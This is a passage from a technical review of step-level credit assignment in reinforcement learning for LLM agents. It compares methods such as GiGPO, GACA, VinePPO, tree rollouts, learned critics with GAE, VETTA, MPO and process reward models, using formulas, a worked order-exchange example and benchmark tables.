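GRAFT's ablations complicate Yao and colleagues' argument that it works because its credit follows the definition of the advantage. Trained directly on that credit, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached only 71.3% success on ALFWorld, about the same as GRPO. Normalizing the credit among the actions at each state raised success to 96.1%. One likely reason is that value changes along a long rollout are small and produce weak updates without normalization. But normalization also departs from the definition of the advantage. When a state has only one recorded action, GRAFT turns that action's credit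 into +1 or −1, however small it was.

### Choosing how much to trust each signal

GiGPO gives the trajectory and step advantages the same weights at every step. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes GACA, which varies them. It measures how improbable the agent's output was at each step, using the average negative log-probability of its tokens, and divides this by the average for the whole rollout. The result, c, is above 1 for unusually improbable outputs. The weight on the step advantage is then:

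λ = min(0.5 + 0.25c, 1)

A = (1 − λ) Aᴱ + λ Aˢ

An average output has a step weight of 0.75, and an output twice as improbable relies entirely on the step advantage. The reasoning is that the agent is less certain at steps with improbable outputs, so different actions are more likely and the choice between them may matter more. When the researchers resampled 64 states, two samples disagreed 17.9% of the time at higher-scoring states, against 10.4% at lower-scoring ones. This greater variation does not show that the choice of action affected the final reward.

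The ALFWorld tests with the 1.5-billion-parameter model compared several ways of setting the weight:

| Weight on the step advantage | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 (trajectory only) | 85.9 |
| 0.5 | 93.1 |
| 0.75 | 92.4 |
| 1 (step only) | 84.6 |
| Adaptive | 96.9 |
| Adaptive, shuffled among the steps of each rollout | 88.5 |

Combining the two signals clearly beat using either alone. The evidence for adapting the weight is weaker. GACA's result comes from one training run, with the best checkpoint picked from evaluations every five updates. The shuffled weights average about 0.75, yet scored 3.9 points lower than a fixed weight of 0.75. Random weights may do some harm, but this gap is as large as GACA's advantage over the best fixed weight, so differences between training runs could explain much of either gap.

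### How much the refinements add

The published success rates rise with almost every new method, but the training conditions changed too:

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT | 85.2 | 87.3 | 74.7 | 75.2 | As quoted by Yao and colleagues |
| GiGPO, rerun | 93.3 | 95.6 | 73.2 | 77.8 | Updated software, longer history, 30-step limit on WebShop |
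| HGPO | 94.9 | 96.0 | 78.1 | 79.3 | Same as the GiGPO rerun |
| GACA | 96.9 | 98.2 | 81.0 | 83.6 | One trained model per setting, selected checkpoints |
| GRAFT | 97.4 | 98.4 | 82.3 | 82.8 | Three seeds, baselines copied from earlier papers |

GiGPO's result on ALFWorld with the smaller model rose from 86.7% to 93.3% when the software and history length changed. Under the same conditions, HGPO added only 1.6 points with the smaller model and 0.3 with the larger one. Its gains on WebShop were larger, at 4.9 and 1.5 points respectively. The trajectory-only control in the GACA experiments reached 85.9%, about 13 points above the GRPO result that Feng and colleagues reported, but it trained for up to 300 updates instead of 150 and used the best checkpoint. Longer training and checkpoint selection may therefore improve results as much as step-level credit does.

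Yao and colleagues provide a better comparison by rerunning two competing methods on newer models. With Qwen3-4B on ALFWorld, GRAFT reached 95.3%, compared with 82.0% for GiGPO and 85.9% for GraphGPO, which rewards steps that shorten the distance to a successful state. They do not report the spread across seeds for these runs. On question-answering tasks, where GRAFT has to match states by similarity, it led GiGPO by only 1.4 points with a 7-billion-parameter model (48.6% against 47.2%).

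GiGPO with equal weight on its episode-level and step-level advantages is a sensible starting point when an environment's states recur. History matching is worth adding if the same screen often follows different events, and a graph is worth adding if many states are visited only once or twice.

### Restoring a state and running it again

If the right states don't recur, a developer can create the comparisons by branching from a restored state. *VinePPO* (2024) introduced this approach in training models for mathematical reasoning. It replaces PPO's critic with K continuations from each intermediate point:

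V(s) ≈ (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_K) / K

A step's credit is the value after it minus the value before it. *VinePPO* reports better results than PPO on several sets of maths problems, and finds that PPO's critic was barely better than chance at ranking candidate steps.

Branching averages out the luck that remains in GiGPO's credit estimates. In rollout D, continuations from the state after the right search would succeed about 90% of the time, and those from the open order about half the time. The search would therefore get a credit of about +0.4, whatever happened to D's own request. It takes about 9 continuations from each of the two states to distinguish this credit from zero at two standard errors. The wrong search's advantage is closer to zero, at −0.2, so it takes about 46 from each state.

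Returning to an earlier point in a maths solution only requires feeding the text up to that point back to the model, though Zhang cautions that even this may not reproduce the original computation exactly. For an agent, the environment must also be restored, including the number of steps remaining.

### What branching costs

Suppose a rollout has T steps, and each continuation runs to the same final step. Running K continuations from every state takes T + K × T(T + 1)/2 environment calls in total, because a continuation from the first state has all T steps to run and one from the last state has only one. Branching from m states spread evenly along the rollout takes about T + K × m × T/2. The table uses the typical lengths of an ALFWorld task (22 steps) and a software-engineering task (64 steps):

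| What runs | Calls, 22 steps | Calls, 64 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary rollout | 22 | 64 |
| Plus 4 continuations from each of 3 chosen states | 154 | 448 |
| Plus 4 continuations from every state | 1,034 | 8,384 |

Branching from three states takes the equivalent of seven ordinary rollouts at either task length. Branching from every state takes the equivalent of 47 rollouts for the shorter task and 131 for the longer one. If the environment has no snapshots, restoring a state requires replaying earlier actions, which nearly doubles the totals for both kinds of branching.

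Comparing actions this way across a whole group takes even more computation. Yao and colleagues point out that if every state in a GRPO group of N rollouts, each T steps long, gets N samples, the total is on the order of N²T continuations, which they consider too many for long tasks. A full tree, where every branch splits again at each step, grows even faster. With two actions per step, 22 steps produce more than 4 million endings. Full trees are practical only when there are few decisions. *Tree-based Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Memory System* (2026) branches at each of three stages, so four options per stage give 64 complete trajectories.

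### Rollout trees for agents

Partial trees reduce computation by branching at selected steps and sharing everything before the branch. Four rollouts that each split in two halfway produce eight final rewards with the computation of six full rollouts. However, the two branches of each rollout share the same beginning, so they explore fewer different openings than eight separate rollouts.

Tree methods differ mainly in how they pass the final rewards back. *TreePS-RAG* (2026), which trains agents to answer questions by searching for documents, gives each step the average final reward of all the attempts that continue from it. *ASCT* (2026) describes Tree-GRPO as using advantages both within a tree and between trees. As in GiGPO, one is a local comparison and the other compares each attempt with the rest of the group.

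*AT²PO* (2026) weights each branch by its entropy:

V(parent) = Σ w(child) × V(child), with w(child) = H(child) / total H of the children

If one branch succeeds, the other fails, and the successful one has three times the entropy, the parent's value is 0.75 instead of the plain average of 0.5. This puts more weight on the steps where the model was uncertain, but the result no longer estimates how often the current agent succeeds. For credit assignment, a plain average over randomly sampled branches is the safer default.

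Where to branch matters more as tasks get longer. *ASCT* describes another method, BPO, that branches where entropy is high. CARL similarly uses the model's uncertainty to choose which states to explore. Uncertainty is an imperfect guide, since an agent may be undecided between two searches that would work equally well. A small pilot can test it by branching at some uncertain states and some random ones, and seeing which produce larger differences in the final reward.

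Developers must also decide whether to train on the branches. Tree-GRPO, BPO and *AT²PO* train on them. This uses every call but gives extra weight to the states they branch from. *ASCT* uses its branches only to estimate the value of actions, and trains the agent on the steps of the original rollout. This keeps the training data closer to what the agent normally encounters, but leaves most of the generated steps unused. The discarded branches can still provide pairs of better and worse actions for preference training.

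## Training a critic to predict success

A critic predicts V directly from the trajectory so far, without running continuations. Developers usually start from a copy of the agent's language model and replace the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number. They then train the critic to minimize the squared error between its prediction at each point and the attempt's final reward. The chance of success can't be determined from one attempt, but the prediction with the lowest average squared error is the average reward of all the attempts that pass through that state, which is the state's value.

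### Generalized advantage estimation

Once every state has a value, the TD error gives each step its own credit. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in their 2015 paper, also adds the TD errors of later steps, with weights that shrink over time:

Âₜ = δₜ + γλ δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² δₜ₊₂ + …

λ ranges from 0 to 1. At λ = 0, a step's credit is its TD error, which relies on the critic's value for the next state. At λ = 1, the values of all later states cancel out, and the credit is the return minus the value of the current state. The table shows credit in the order exchange for three settings of λ, with exact values and no discount.

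| Rollout | Steps from the open order | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right search; request succeeds | +0.4, +0.1 | +0.45, +0.1 | +0.5, +0.1 |
| B | Wrong search; back; right search; request succeeds | −0.2, +0.2, +0.4, +0.1 | +0.01, +0.43, +0.45, +0.1 | +0.5, +0.7, +0.5, +0.1 |
| C | Wrong search; wrong exchange submitted | −0.2, −0.3 | −0.35, −0.3 | −0.5, −0.3 |
| D | Right search; request times out | +0.4, −0.9 | −0.05, −0.9 | −0.5, −0.9 |

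With λ = 1, the searches in B and D are miscredited as they are under GRPO, while with λ = 0 the timeout affects only the credit for D's request. A low λ therefore removes most of the noise, as long as the critic's predictions are accurate.

### How a wrong value moves credit

Suppose the critic can't distinguish the right product's page from the wrong one's. The agent reaches the wrong page twice as often, so the best single prediction for both is 1/3 × 0.9 + 2/3 × 0.3 = 0.5. The value with the order open is also 0.5, so at λ = 0 every search gets zero credit, and the request gets +0.5 in A and −0.5 in D. On average, a correct request gets the +0.4 that should go to the right search. That credit is wasted, because the agent has no other option at that point.

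An overestimate can reward a mistake. If the critic predicts 0.8 after B's wrong search, where the true value is 0.3, the search gets +0.3 and going back gets −0.3. More rollouts don't correct this, because the critic makes the same error every time. The error distorts the comparison between the wrong search and other actions B could have taken instead. Going back still scores 0.5 higher than submitting the wrong exchange, which gets −0.8, because a wrong value for a state shifts the scores of all actions taken from it by the same amount.

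Raising λ reduces the effect of the critic's errors, because an action's credit includes only γ(1 − λ) times the error in the next state's value. With no discount (γ = 1), the wrong search gets 0.5 too much credit at λ = 0 and 0.025 too much at λ = 0.95.

### Values for whole steps

In PPO for language models, the critic usually predicts a value before every token, and the weights in GAE shrink with every token. At λ = 0.99, the weight falls below 1% after about 460 tokens, so the result of a step may barely affect the credit at the start of a long response. A critic that predicts one value per step avoids this because the weights shrink only once per step.

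*ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and Kumar, 2024) divides the problem into two levels. At the upper level, a critic learns the value of whole utterances, the complete messages or actions that the agent sends. The critic is off-policy, meaning it can keep learning from attempts by earlier versions of the agent. At the lower level, the utterance's value guides a policy gradient that trains the agent token by token. Zhou and colleagues ran experiments online, with the agent collecting new attempts as it trained, and also built an offline variant that learns from recorded data. Zhang regards ArCHer as the pioneer of this two-level approach for language-model agents.

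*Turn-PPO* (2025) uses the step-level critic in PPO. PPO makes several updates from each batch of rollouts. For each output, it computes an importance ratio, the output's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the agent produced it. Once the ratio leaves a narrow range around 1, clipping removes the incentive to move it further from 1. Turn-PPO estimates one value and one advantage per step, and applies the ratio and the clipping to each complete response.

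In *VETTA*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared Turn-PPO with a token-level critic that carries credit across steps. They used Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle that the agent sees as images, and ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science tasks. The last row shows VETTA, their own method, which combines step and token credit. The figures are success rates in percent.

| Method | Sokoban, sparse reward | Sokoban, dense reward | ScienceWorld |
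|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 28.7 | 60.9 | 38.1 |
| GiGPO | 63.8 | 47.7 | 40.2 |
| PPO, token-level critic | 35.4 | 29.2 | 40.6 |
| Turn-PPO | 78.1 | 78.7 | 50.7 |
| VETTA | 84.9 | 80.7 | 52.2 |

Turn-PPO scored more than 40 points higher than the token-level critic on Sokoban and 10 points higher on ScienceWorld, but it did worse on WebShop. The GRPO and GiGPO results for Sokoban are far below the 67.1% and 81.0% that Feng and colleagues reported for a box-pushing puzzle with a model of the same size. The puzzles or settings may differ, so Turn-PPO's lead over these two methods is less certain.

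Chen and colleagues also point out that the PPO version in the GiGPO experiments copied the final reward to the end of every step and computed GAE separately within each one, so no credit passed between steps. When they carried credit across steps, the 7-billion-parameter model's success rate on WebShop was 74.8%, compared with 68.7% in the original results and 75.2% for GiGPO. The original comparison therefore understates how well a critic can work.

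Two other designs change what the critic predicts or receives as input. HiPER uses one shared critic with two outputs, one for planning subgoals and one for carrying out actions. SWEET-RL's critic receives information during training that the agent never gets, as Yu, Yang and colleagues explain in *ProAct* (2026). In the order exchange, this could be the correct product's number, which would let the critic immediately tell the right page from the wrong one. The agent doesn't need the number once deployed, because the critic is used only during training. The credit remains correct on average if the extra information is fixed before the agent acts and the values are accurate.

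### Why critics fail on long trajectories

A final reward provides one label per attempt, however many steps the attempt has. In a 64-step failure, the critic gets the same target of 0 for all 64 states, including those where the agent was doing well. Li, Elmahdy and colleagues (2026) note in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agents via Turn-Level Importance Sampling* that a late reward leaves the values in the middle of a trajectory poorly constrained. If the critic learns from its own prediction for the next state, an error at step 40 becomes part of the target for step 39, and so on backward. Training on the final reward at every step avoids this, but the targets are noisier.

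The critic also has few attempts to learn from. Yu and colleagues contrast language models with the small networks of earlier reinforcement learning, which could collect millions of steps to train an accurate critic. In their tests, a 4-billion-parameter model took 3 to 6 seconds to generate one step, so a 64-step attempt would take about 3 to 6 minutes. Their alternative, MC-Critic, replaces the trained critic with the average result of quick rollouts in which a random player takes over from the agent. These rollouts take little compute in games like Sokoban and the number puzzle 2048, but a state's value for a random player can be very different from its value for the agent.

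The correct values also change as the agent learns. If the agent in the order exchange improves its chance of going back after a wrong search from 0.6 to 0.9, the value with the order open rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the value after a wrong search rises from 0.3 to 0.675. The pages are the same, but a critic that was exact a few updates ago now underestimates the value after a wrong search by more than a third of the whole range.

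A critic as large as the agent roughly doubles the memory that training needs for model weights and optimizer data. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, a full-depth critic also took up 25.6% of the time in each training step on ALFWorld and 27.8% on WebShop.

Making the critic larger may not help. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) froze an 8-billion-parameter model and trained critics of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict its success on maths problems. The critics' error was similar at every size but varied sharply between random seeds. Shan and colleagues attribute this partly to ordinary critics outputting a value in a single pass. In theory, a fixed-depth transformer of any practical size can't compute some value functions in one pass. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that the values in a typical agent task are that hard to compute.

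### A training run that collapsed

Li and colleagues recorded a failed run of token-level PPO on a search task with a 7-billion-parameter model. In the first signs of failure, the importance ratios of formatting tokens varied widely at steps 243 and 247, and the model increasingly failed to follow the required output format after step 250. Between about steps 250 and 300, the critic's advantages became highly variable and the share of valid tool calls collapsed. The policy gradient then exploded, and the success rate collapsed too.

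The cause isn't clear from this run alone, because critic errors and unstable ratios appeared together. Li and colleagues then replaced the token ratios with one ratio per step, the geometric mean of its tokens' ratios. They call this turn-level PPO, but unlike the method in *Turn-PPO*, it keeps the token-level critic. This made the gradient several orders of magnitude smaller, although performance still dropped sharply at times. Shrinking updates from heavily clipped batches removed the remaining collapses on two question-answering datasets, in results averaged over three runs.

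Neither change altered how the critic estimates advantages. GRPO, which has no critic, was also unstable on the dataset used to test it. Reusing old rollouts for too many updates therefore seems to contribute more to the problem than the critic does. A developer who sees a similar collapse should check the importance ratios before giving up on critics.

### Combining step and token credit

*Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Ren, Yang et al., 2026) examined where a critic's values change, using 2,048 trajectories (16,323 steps) from eight checkpoints of one search agent. In the median trajectory, differences between steps accounted for 89.5% of the variation in value, and differences between tokens within a step accounted for the rest. These values are the critic's predictions in a single run, so the true values may not follow the same pattern.

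Their method, MPO, first applies GAE to whole steps. A step's TD error is the sum of the TD errors of its tokens, because the values inside the step cancel out. MPO then adds the differences between tokens:

credit of a token = step advantage + β × (token advantage − average token advantage in that step)

Subtracting the average keeps the mean of the tokens' credits equal to the step advantage. If a step has an advantage of +0.4 and its three tokens have advantages of 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1, then with β = 1 the tokens' credits are +0.7, +0.4 and +0.1. MPO also uses one importance ratio per step.

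Ren and colleagues trained models with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters on search, tool use and business automation. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved in one attempt on two search benchmarks and one automation benchmark. SAO is a critic method that carries token-level credit across steps.

| Method | BrowseComp-Plus, 4B | BrowseComp-Plus, 30B | GAIA, 4B | GAIA, 30B | Automation Bench, 4B | Automation Bench, 30B |
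|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.3 | 41.8 | 33.9 | 31.0 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| PPO | 40.9 | 45.2 | 31.7 | 35.7 | 11.7 | 14.2 |
| SAO | 43.8 | 45.4 | 35.6 | 39.6 | 12.1 | 14.2 |
| MPO | 48.1 | 50.3 | 39.5 | 43.4 | 13.3 | 15.0 |

All three critic methods beat GRPO by a wide margin on Automation Bench, but plain PPO scored lower than GRPO on GAIA with the smaller model. MPO scored highest throughout. Each result comes from the best checkpoint of a single training run.

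The ablations cast some doubt on the idea that most of the useful information lies between steps. With step credit alone (β = 0), the 4-billion-parameter model scored 41.8% on BrowseComp-Plus and 34.2% on GAIA, below SAO on both. Adding the differences between tokens raised these scores by 6.3 and 5.3 points. The single ratio per step also contributed to MPO's gain, since going back to token ratios lowered scores on the two benchmarks by 2.4 and 3.1 points.

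VETTA combines the two kinds of credit with the same formula, but trains a separate output head for each. One head predicts a value before each step, and the other before each token. Both heads share a critic that keeps only the first two of the language model's 28 layers (36 in the model used for Sokoban).

Chen and colleagues tested the combination on WebShop with a 1.5-billion-parameter model:

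| Credit used to train the agent | Heads trained | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Token | 44.8 |
| Step | Step | 68.0 |
| Token | Both | 67.4 |
| Step | Both | 59.8 |
| Step plus token, without subtracting the average | Both | 55.0 |
| Step plus token, with the average subtracted | Both | 72.8 |

Subtracting the average made a difference of almost 18 points. However, VETTA gives the token part triple weight on WebShop, so leaving the average in shifts the step's credit three times as much as at normal weight. A critic trained only on steps came within 5 points of the full method, so it is a reasonable first version to build.

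Using two layers instead of all 28 reduced the critic's time per training step from 152.0 to 19.7 seconds on ALFWorld and from 92.2 to 7.9 seconds on WebShop. The agent also had a higher success rate with the smaller critic on both. Like the maths experiments by Shan and colleagues, this suggests that an ordinary critic isn't limited by its size.

VETTA's advantage over methods without a critic is harder to establish. With the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models, it reached 91.9% and 95.5% on ALFWorld, and 73.8% and 76.0% on WebShop. These results beat the original GiGPO figures, but the later GiGPO rerun did better in three of the four settings. VETTA's averages also come from three seeds that change only how the trained agent samples its outputs, so they don't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

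### Critics that reason or classify

Shan and colleagues address the limits of single-pass prediction with GenAC, a generative critic that writes out its reasoning before giving a score from 0 to 10. They convert this score into a value between 0 and 1. The critic's prompt includes the agent's size and recent average reward, because a stronger agent is more likely to succeed from the same partial solution. They train the critic by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 − (r − v)², where r is the final result and v is the predicted value.

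Accurate predictions depended heavily on knowledge of the agent. Given the same prompt, GPT-5 predicted the agent's chance of success with a mean squared error of 0.129, compared with 0.051 for the trained 8-billion-parameter critic. A strong general model can therefore judge a partial solution well but still poorly predict a particular agent's chance of success.

Shan and colleagues tested GenAC only on mathematical reasoning. Across six benchmarks, it averaged 51.9%, compared with 50.4% for VC-PPO (PPO with a pretrained ordinary critic) and 50.2% for GRPO. Each training iteration took about 2.1 times as much computation as standard PPO. Training agents would probably take more computation, since the critic would have to reason about a much longer history at every step.

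*Start Classifying* (2026) uses a categorical critic, which predicts probabilities for 101 ranges of value instead of a single number. The training target, built with a method called HL-Gauss, puts most of its weight on the ranges close to the observed return. PPO then uses the average of the predicted distribution as the value, so nothing else in the algorithm changes.

*Start Classifying* covers reasoning and one agent task. On five sets of maths problems, HL-Gauss raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 15.9% with ordinary PPO to 18.7%. On seven question-answering datasets with a search tool, it raised average accuracy from 44.9% to 47.1%. DAPO, which has no critic, reached 16.0% on the maths problems and 43.6% on question answering. Classification alone doesn't explain the gain, because a critic with only two categories, success and failure, scored 15.5% on the maths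 problems.

The training used λ = 1, where the critic affects only the baseline, so a better critic can't change the average policy gradient. The improvement presumably comes from less noise or from how clipping affects the updates. HL-Gauss has not been tested on agents at a lower λ, where the critic's accuracy would also affect which step gets the credit.

### Checking whether a critic can be trusted

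The first check is whether the critic is calibrated. Among states where it predicts a 70% chance of success, about 70% of attempts should succeed. A developer can hold out tasks from the critic's training, run the current agent on them, and group the predictions by value and by position in the trajectory. Position matters because a critic can be accurate near the end, where success or failure is obvious, and badly wrong in the middle. It helps to repeat the check during training because the correct values change as the agent changes.

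Running continuations from saved states measures a critic's accuracy more precisely. *Start Classifying* compared critics at four points in each attempt at a set of competition maths problems. It ran 256 continuations from each point, enough to estimate the chance of success with a standard error of at most about 0.03. HL-Gauss reduced the Brier score (the average squared error of the predicted probabilities) by 19% compared with an ordinary critic. The difference was largest at points where the agent was more likely to fail than succeed, because the ordinary critic's predictions there tended to be too high.

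The same experiments compared the average advantage of successful attempts with that of failed ones. The ordinary critic gave +0.23 for successes and −0.60 for failures, while HL-Gauss gave about +0.46 and −0.46. If a critic is right on average, the advantages of all attempts add up to zero, so the two averages should be equal in size only when half the attempts succeed. Equal sizes therefore don't by themselves show that a critic is accurate.

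A critic must rank states correctly as well as be well calibrated. In the order exchange, a critic that always predicts 0.5 is perfectly calibrated at every step position, yet at λ = 0 it gives every search zero credit. Shan and colleagues tested ranking by generating several possible next parts of a maths solution, estimating the value of each from continuations, and checking whether the critic scored the best one highest. With two candidates, the ordinary critic chose correctly 60% of the time and the generative critic 71%, compared with 50% for guessing. With eight, they chose correctly 20% and 33% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The equivalent test for an agent is to compare several actions from the same restored state.

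Training software often reports explained variance, the share of the variation in final rewards that the critic's predictions account for. An accurate critic can have low explained variance. With the order open, even exact values explain none of the variation, because every attempt has the same 50% chance, while after the first search exact values explain 32%. Ren and colleagues add that explained variance depends on how much the rewards of each agent's own attempts vary, so a higher figure for one method doesn't prove that its critic is more accurate.

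These checks can guide the choice of λ. A calibrated critic is useful as a baseline at λ = 1 even if it ranks actions poorly. If it also ranks them well at most step positions, a lower λ should reduce noise without moving much credit to the wrong steps.

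## Scoring steps with a process reward model

A process reward model (PRM) reads the history so far and scores the agent's latest or proposed step. Many PRMs estimate the action value Q(s, a), which makes them similar to critics, which usually estimate the state value V(s). The two differ mainly in how developers use them. Developers train a critic alongside one agent and stop using it when training ends. They usually train a PRM separately and often keep it fixed while the agent learns. After the agent's training, they can also use the PRM to rank the actions an agent proposes.

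### Why correctness is a poor label for agent steps

The first PRMs for language models scored mathematical reasoning, where each line either follows from the earlier lines or doesn't, and one invalid line can ruin a proof. A search query can't be checked this way, because a sensible query can return nothing useful and a bad one may waste only a single step. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao et al., 2025) gives the example of a web agent that clicks the wrong button and then presses the back button. It also describes an agent that has to leave a page to log in before it can post a comment there, a step that looks like a detour but is necessary for the task.

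In the order exchange, a wrong search still leads to success 30% of the time, so labelling it 0 understates its value. The customer lookup is correct every time, but its advantage is zero because the agent has no alternative. A useful score should therefore reflect the chance of success after a step, or how much the step changed that chance.

### Where the scores come from

Human labels are expensive. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, cite a maths project that used 800,000 of them. Developers of agents mostly rely on four automatic sources:

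| Source of the score | Main cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations | Many environment calls for every labelled step | Noise when there are few continuations |
| TD targets | Ordinary rollouts | The scorer's own mistakes enter its training targets |
| A judging model | Extra model calls over long histories | High scores for steps that only look sensible |
| Log-probability ratio between two models | A pass through each model, and sometimes training one of them | Differences in style or general training that have nothing to do with the task |

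In the Monte Carlo method that Xi and colleagues use for comparison, a step gets the label 1 if any of 16 continuations succeeds, and 0 otherwise. This rule works badly when the agent can recover from mistakes. In the order exchange, at least one of 16 continuations succeeds after a wrong search 99.7% of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁶), so right and wrong searches get almost identical labels. Averaging the 16 results would give about 0.9 for a right search and 0.3 for a wrong one.

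### AgentPRM: promise and progress

Xi and colleagues train AgentPRM to capture two quantities. Promise is the action value. Progress is the advantage, which they compute as the change in action value from one step to the next. Writing qₜ for the model's score and Q̂ₜ for its target, the loss for a step is:

½ (qₜ − Q̂ₜ)² + β [(qₜ − qₜ₋₁) − (Q̂ₜ − Q̂ₜ₋₁)]²

The second term penalizes errors in the difference between neighbouring steps. Opening the order has an action value of 0.5 and the right search has a value of 0.9, so the correct progress is +0.4. If the model scores them 0.6 and 1.0, both scores are 0.1 too high, but the progress is still +0.4 and the second term is zero. If it scores them 0.6 and 0.8, each score is still off by 0.1, so the first term is unchanged, but the progress is only +0.2 and the second term becomes 0.04β. Xi and colleagues set β to 1.

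This definition of progress assumes that an action always leads to the same next state. If the same search could return different products, the next step would get credit for a lucky result or blame for an unlucky one.

AgentPRM's training targets come from generalized advantage estimation with λ = 0.95, using its own predictions. The target for the last step is the final reward. This method uses 16 ordinary rollouts per task. The Monte Carlo comparison uses one rollout per task and runs 16 continuations from each of its steps. It required 1.9 times as many tokens on WebShop and 2.8 times as many on BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions. Attempts had at most 6 steps on WebShop and 20 on BabyAI. On a 64-step task, the Monte Carlo method would need about 32 times as many environment calls.

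AgentPRM also scored higher with TD targets than with Monte Carlo labels, with 76.0 against 70.5 on WebShop and 89.8 against 88.3 on BabyAI. But the Monte Carlo labels used the any-success rule, so the experiment doesn't show that TD targets beat labels averaged over continuations.

The main tests use beam search. The agent proposes several actions from each partial attempt, the reward model scores them, and the search continues from the best ones. The table shows results for a 3-billion-parameter agent that proposes eight actions from each partial attempt, with the search keeping eight attempts at a time. TextCraft is a text game about crafting items. The figures are success rates in percent, except on BabyAI, where they are rewards out of 100.

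| Method | WebShop | BabyAI | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned agent, one attempt | 46.0 | 67.4 | 29.8 |
| Search with a model of the final reward | 57.0 | 83.7 | 43.3 |
| Search with a model trained on the final reward copied to every step | 54.5 | 89.1 | 44.3 |
| Search with AgentPRM | 76.0 | 89.8 | 56.7 |

With only 90 to 100 test tasks per benchmark, AgentPRM's lead is large on WebShop and TextCraft but negligible on BabyAI. Search uses far more computation than a single attempt, and it requires copying the environment whenever two surviving attempts share a history.

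Sanjiban Choudhury's *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) presents a different method also called AgentPRM. *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a lightweight actor-critic method that computes its targets from Monte Carlo rollouts. The version by Xi and colleagues uses TD targets and trains the scorer separately from the agent.

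### Deriving a step reward from two models

A log-probability ratio can serve as a step score because of how training changes a model. Suppose training can change the agent's choice in one state, but pays a penalty for moving away from a reference model. It maximizes the average action value minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities are from the reference. The best new probabilities are:

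π(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) × exp(Q(s, a) / β) / Z(s)

Z(s) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives:

β log [π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)] = Q(s, a) − β log Z(s)

The last term is the same for every action in a state, so the log ratio ranks actions by their action values. With the order open and β = 1, the best probability for the right search is 0.477, up from 0.333. The log ratios are +0.36 for the right search and −0.24 for the wrong one, and their gap of 0.6 matches the gap between the action values. Each log ratio is about 0.04 below the true advantage because β log Z is 0.54, while the plain average is 0.5.

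An implicit PRM applies this relationship in reverse. Developers train a language model so that the log ratios between its probabilities and a reference model's predict which attempts succeeded, then use each step's log ratio as its reward. The environment's responses have the same probability under both models, so they cancel out, and a trajectory's reward is the sum of its step rewards. The final results directly constrain only this sum. The model must learn how to divide it among the steps from trajectories that share some steps and differ in others, so it can still credit the wrong step.

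### iStar and ITPO

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, use this idea in iStar. Their scorer learns from pairs of attempts at the same task, one better than the other, by minimizing:

−log σ(score of better trajectory − score of worse trajectory)

The function σ turns the difference into a probability. This is a trajectory-level version of direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to train on preferences. The reference model is the agent's previous version, and the scorer trains on the agent's latest rollouts throughout training. iStar normalizes each step's reward across all steps in the group and, like GiGPO, adds the weighted result to the trajectory advantage. If every attempt in a group fails, the scorer has no pair to learn from, but it can still distinguish between the steps.

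With 7-billion-parameter models and RLOO as the underlying algorithm, iStar reached 86.5% on WebShop and 91.7% on a visual box-pushing puzzle. RLOO alone reached 77.4% on WebShop and 86.3% on the puzzle, and GiGPO reached 84.1% and 85.9%. iStar's lead over GiGPO on WebShop is smaller than the variation between GiGPO's three seeds.

Liu and colleagues also report improvements of 14% and 48% on difficult social conversations. The scores rose by 0.14 points (7.92 to 8.06) and 0.48 points (6.68 to 7.16) on a 10-point scale, so the relative gains are about 2% and 7%.

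The ablations suggest that both the size of the scored unit and how the signals are combined matter. On WebShop, scoring tokens instead of steps lowered success from 89.1% to 82.0%. Adding the step rewards to the final reward before computing advantages lowered it to 81.3%. Each result comes from one seed.

In ITPO, Wang, Chen and colleagues apply implicit rewards to conversations with users. They train the scorer to predict a conversation's final reward, without forming pairs, and add up the token scores within each step. In a tutoring example, scores for words such as "with" and "please" fluctuated during training, but the most important step ranked first from update 20 onward. Across the tutoring data, step rankings also settled much sooner than token rankings. That comparison measures agreement with the scorer's own later output, so it shows stability, not accuracy.

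A variant, Norm-ITPO, turns the step scores Sₖ into shares of the final reward R:

reward for step k = R × exp(Sₖ / η) / Σⱼ exp(Sⱼ / η)

If the three steps of a successful conversation score 1, 0 and 0, and η = 1, they get 58%, 21% and 21% of the reward. A small η gives almost all of the reward to the highest-scoring step, and a large η divides it nearly equally. If the final reward is zero, every step gets zero, so the scores can't separate good steps from bad ones in a failed conversation.

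ITPO outperformed training with the final reward alone, with token-level implicit rewards and with a judging model on tutoring, document writing and medical recommendations. A language model simulated the user in all three tasks, so the gains may depend partly on how that model behaves.

### Progress advantage: scores without training a scorer

*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that many released models already come in suitable pairs, consisting of the final model after reinforcement learning and its base or an earlier checkpoint. The paper calls the log ratio between the two models' probabilities the progress advantage. It proves that this ratio equals the advantage, up to the scale β, if the final model is optimal for its KL-penalized training objective. The proof holds even when the environment responds unpredictably, because the action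 value already averages over the possible responses.

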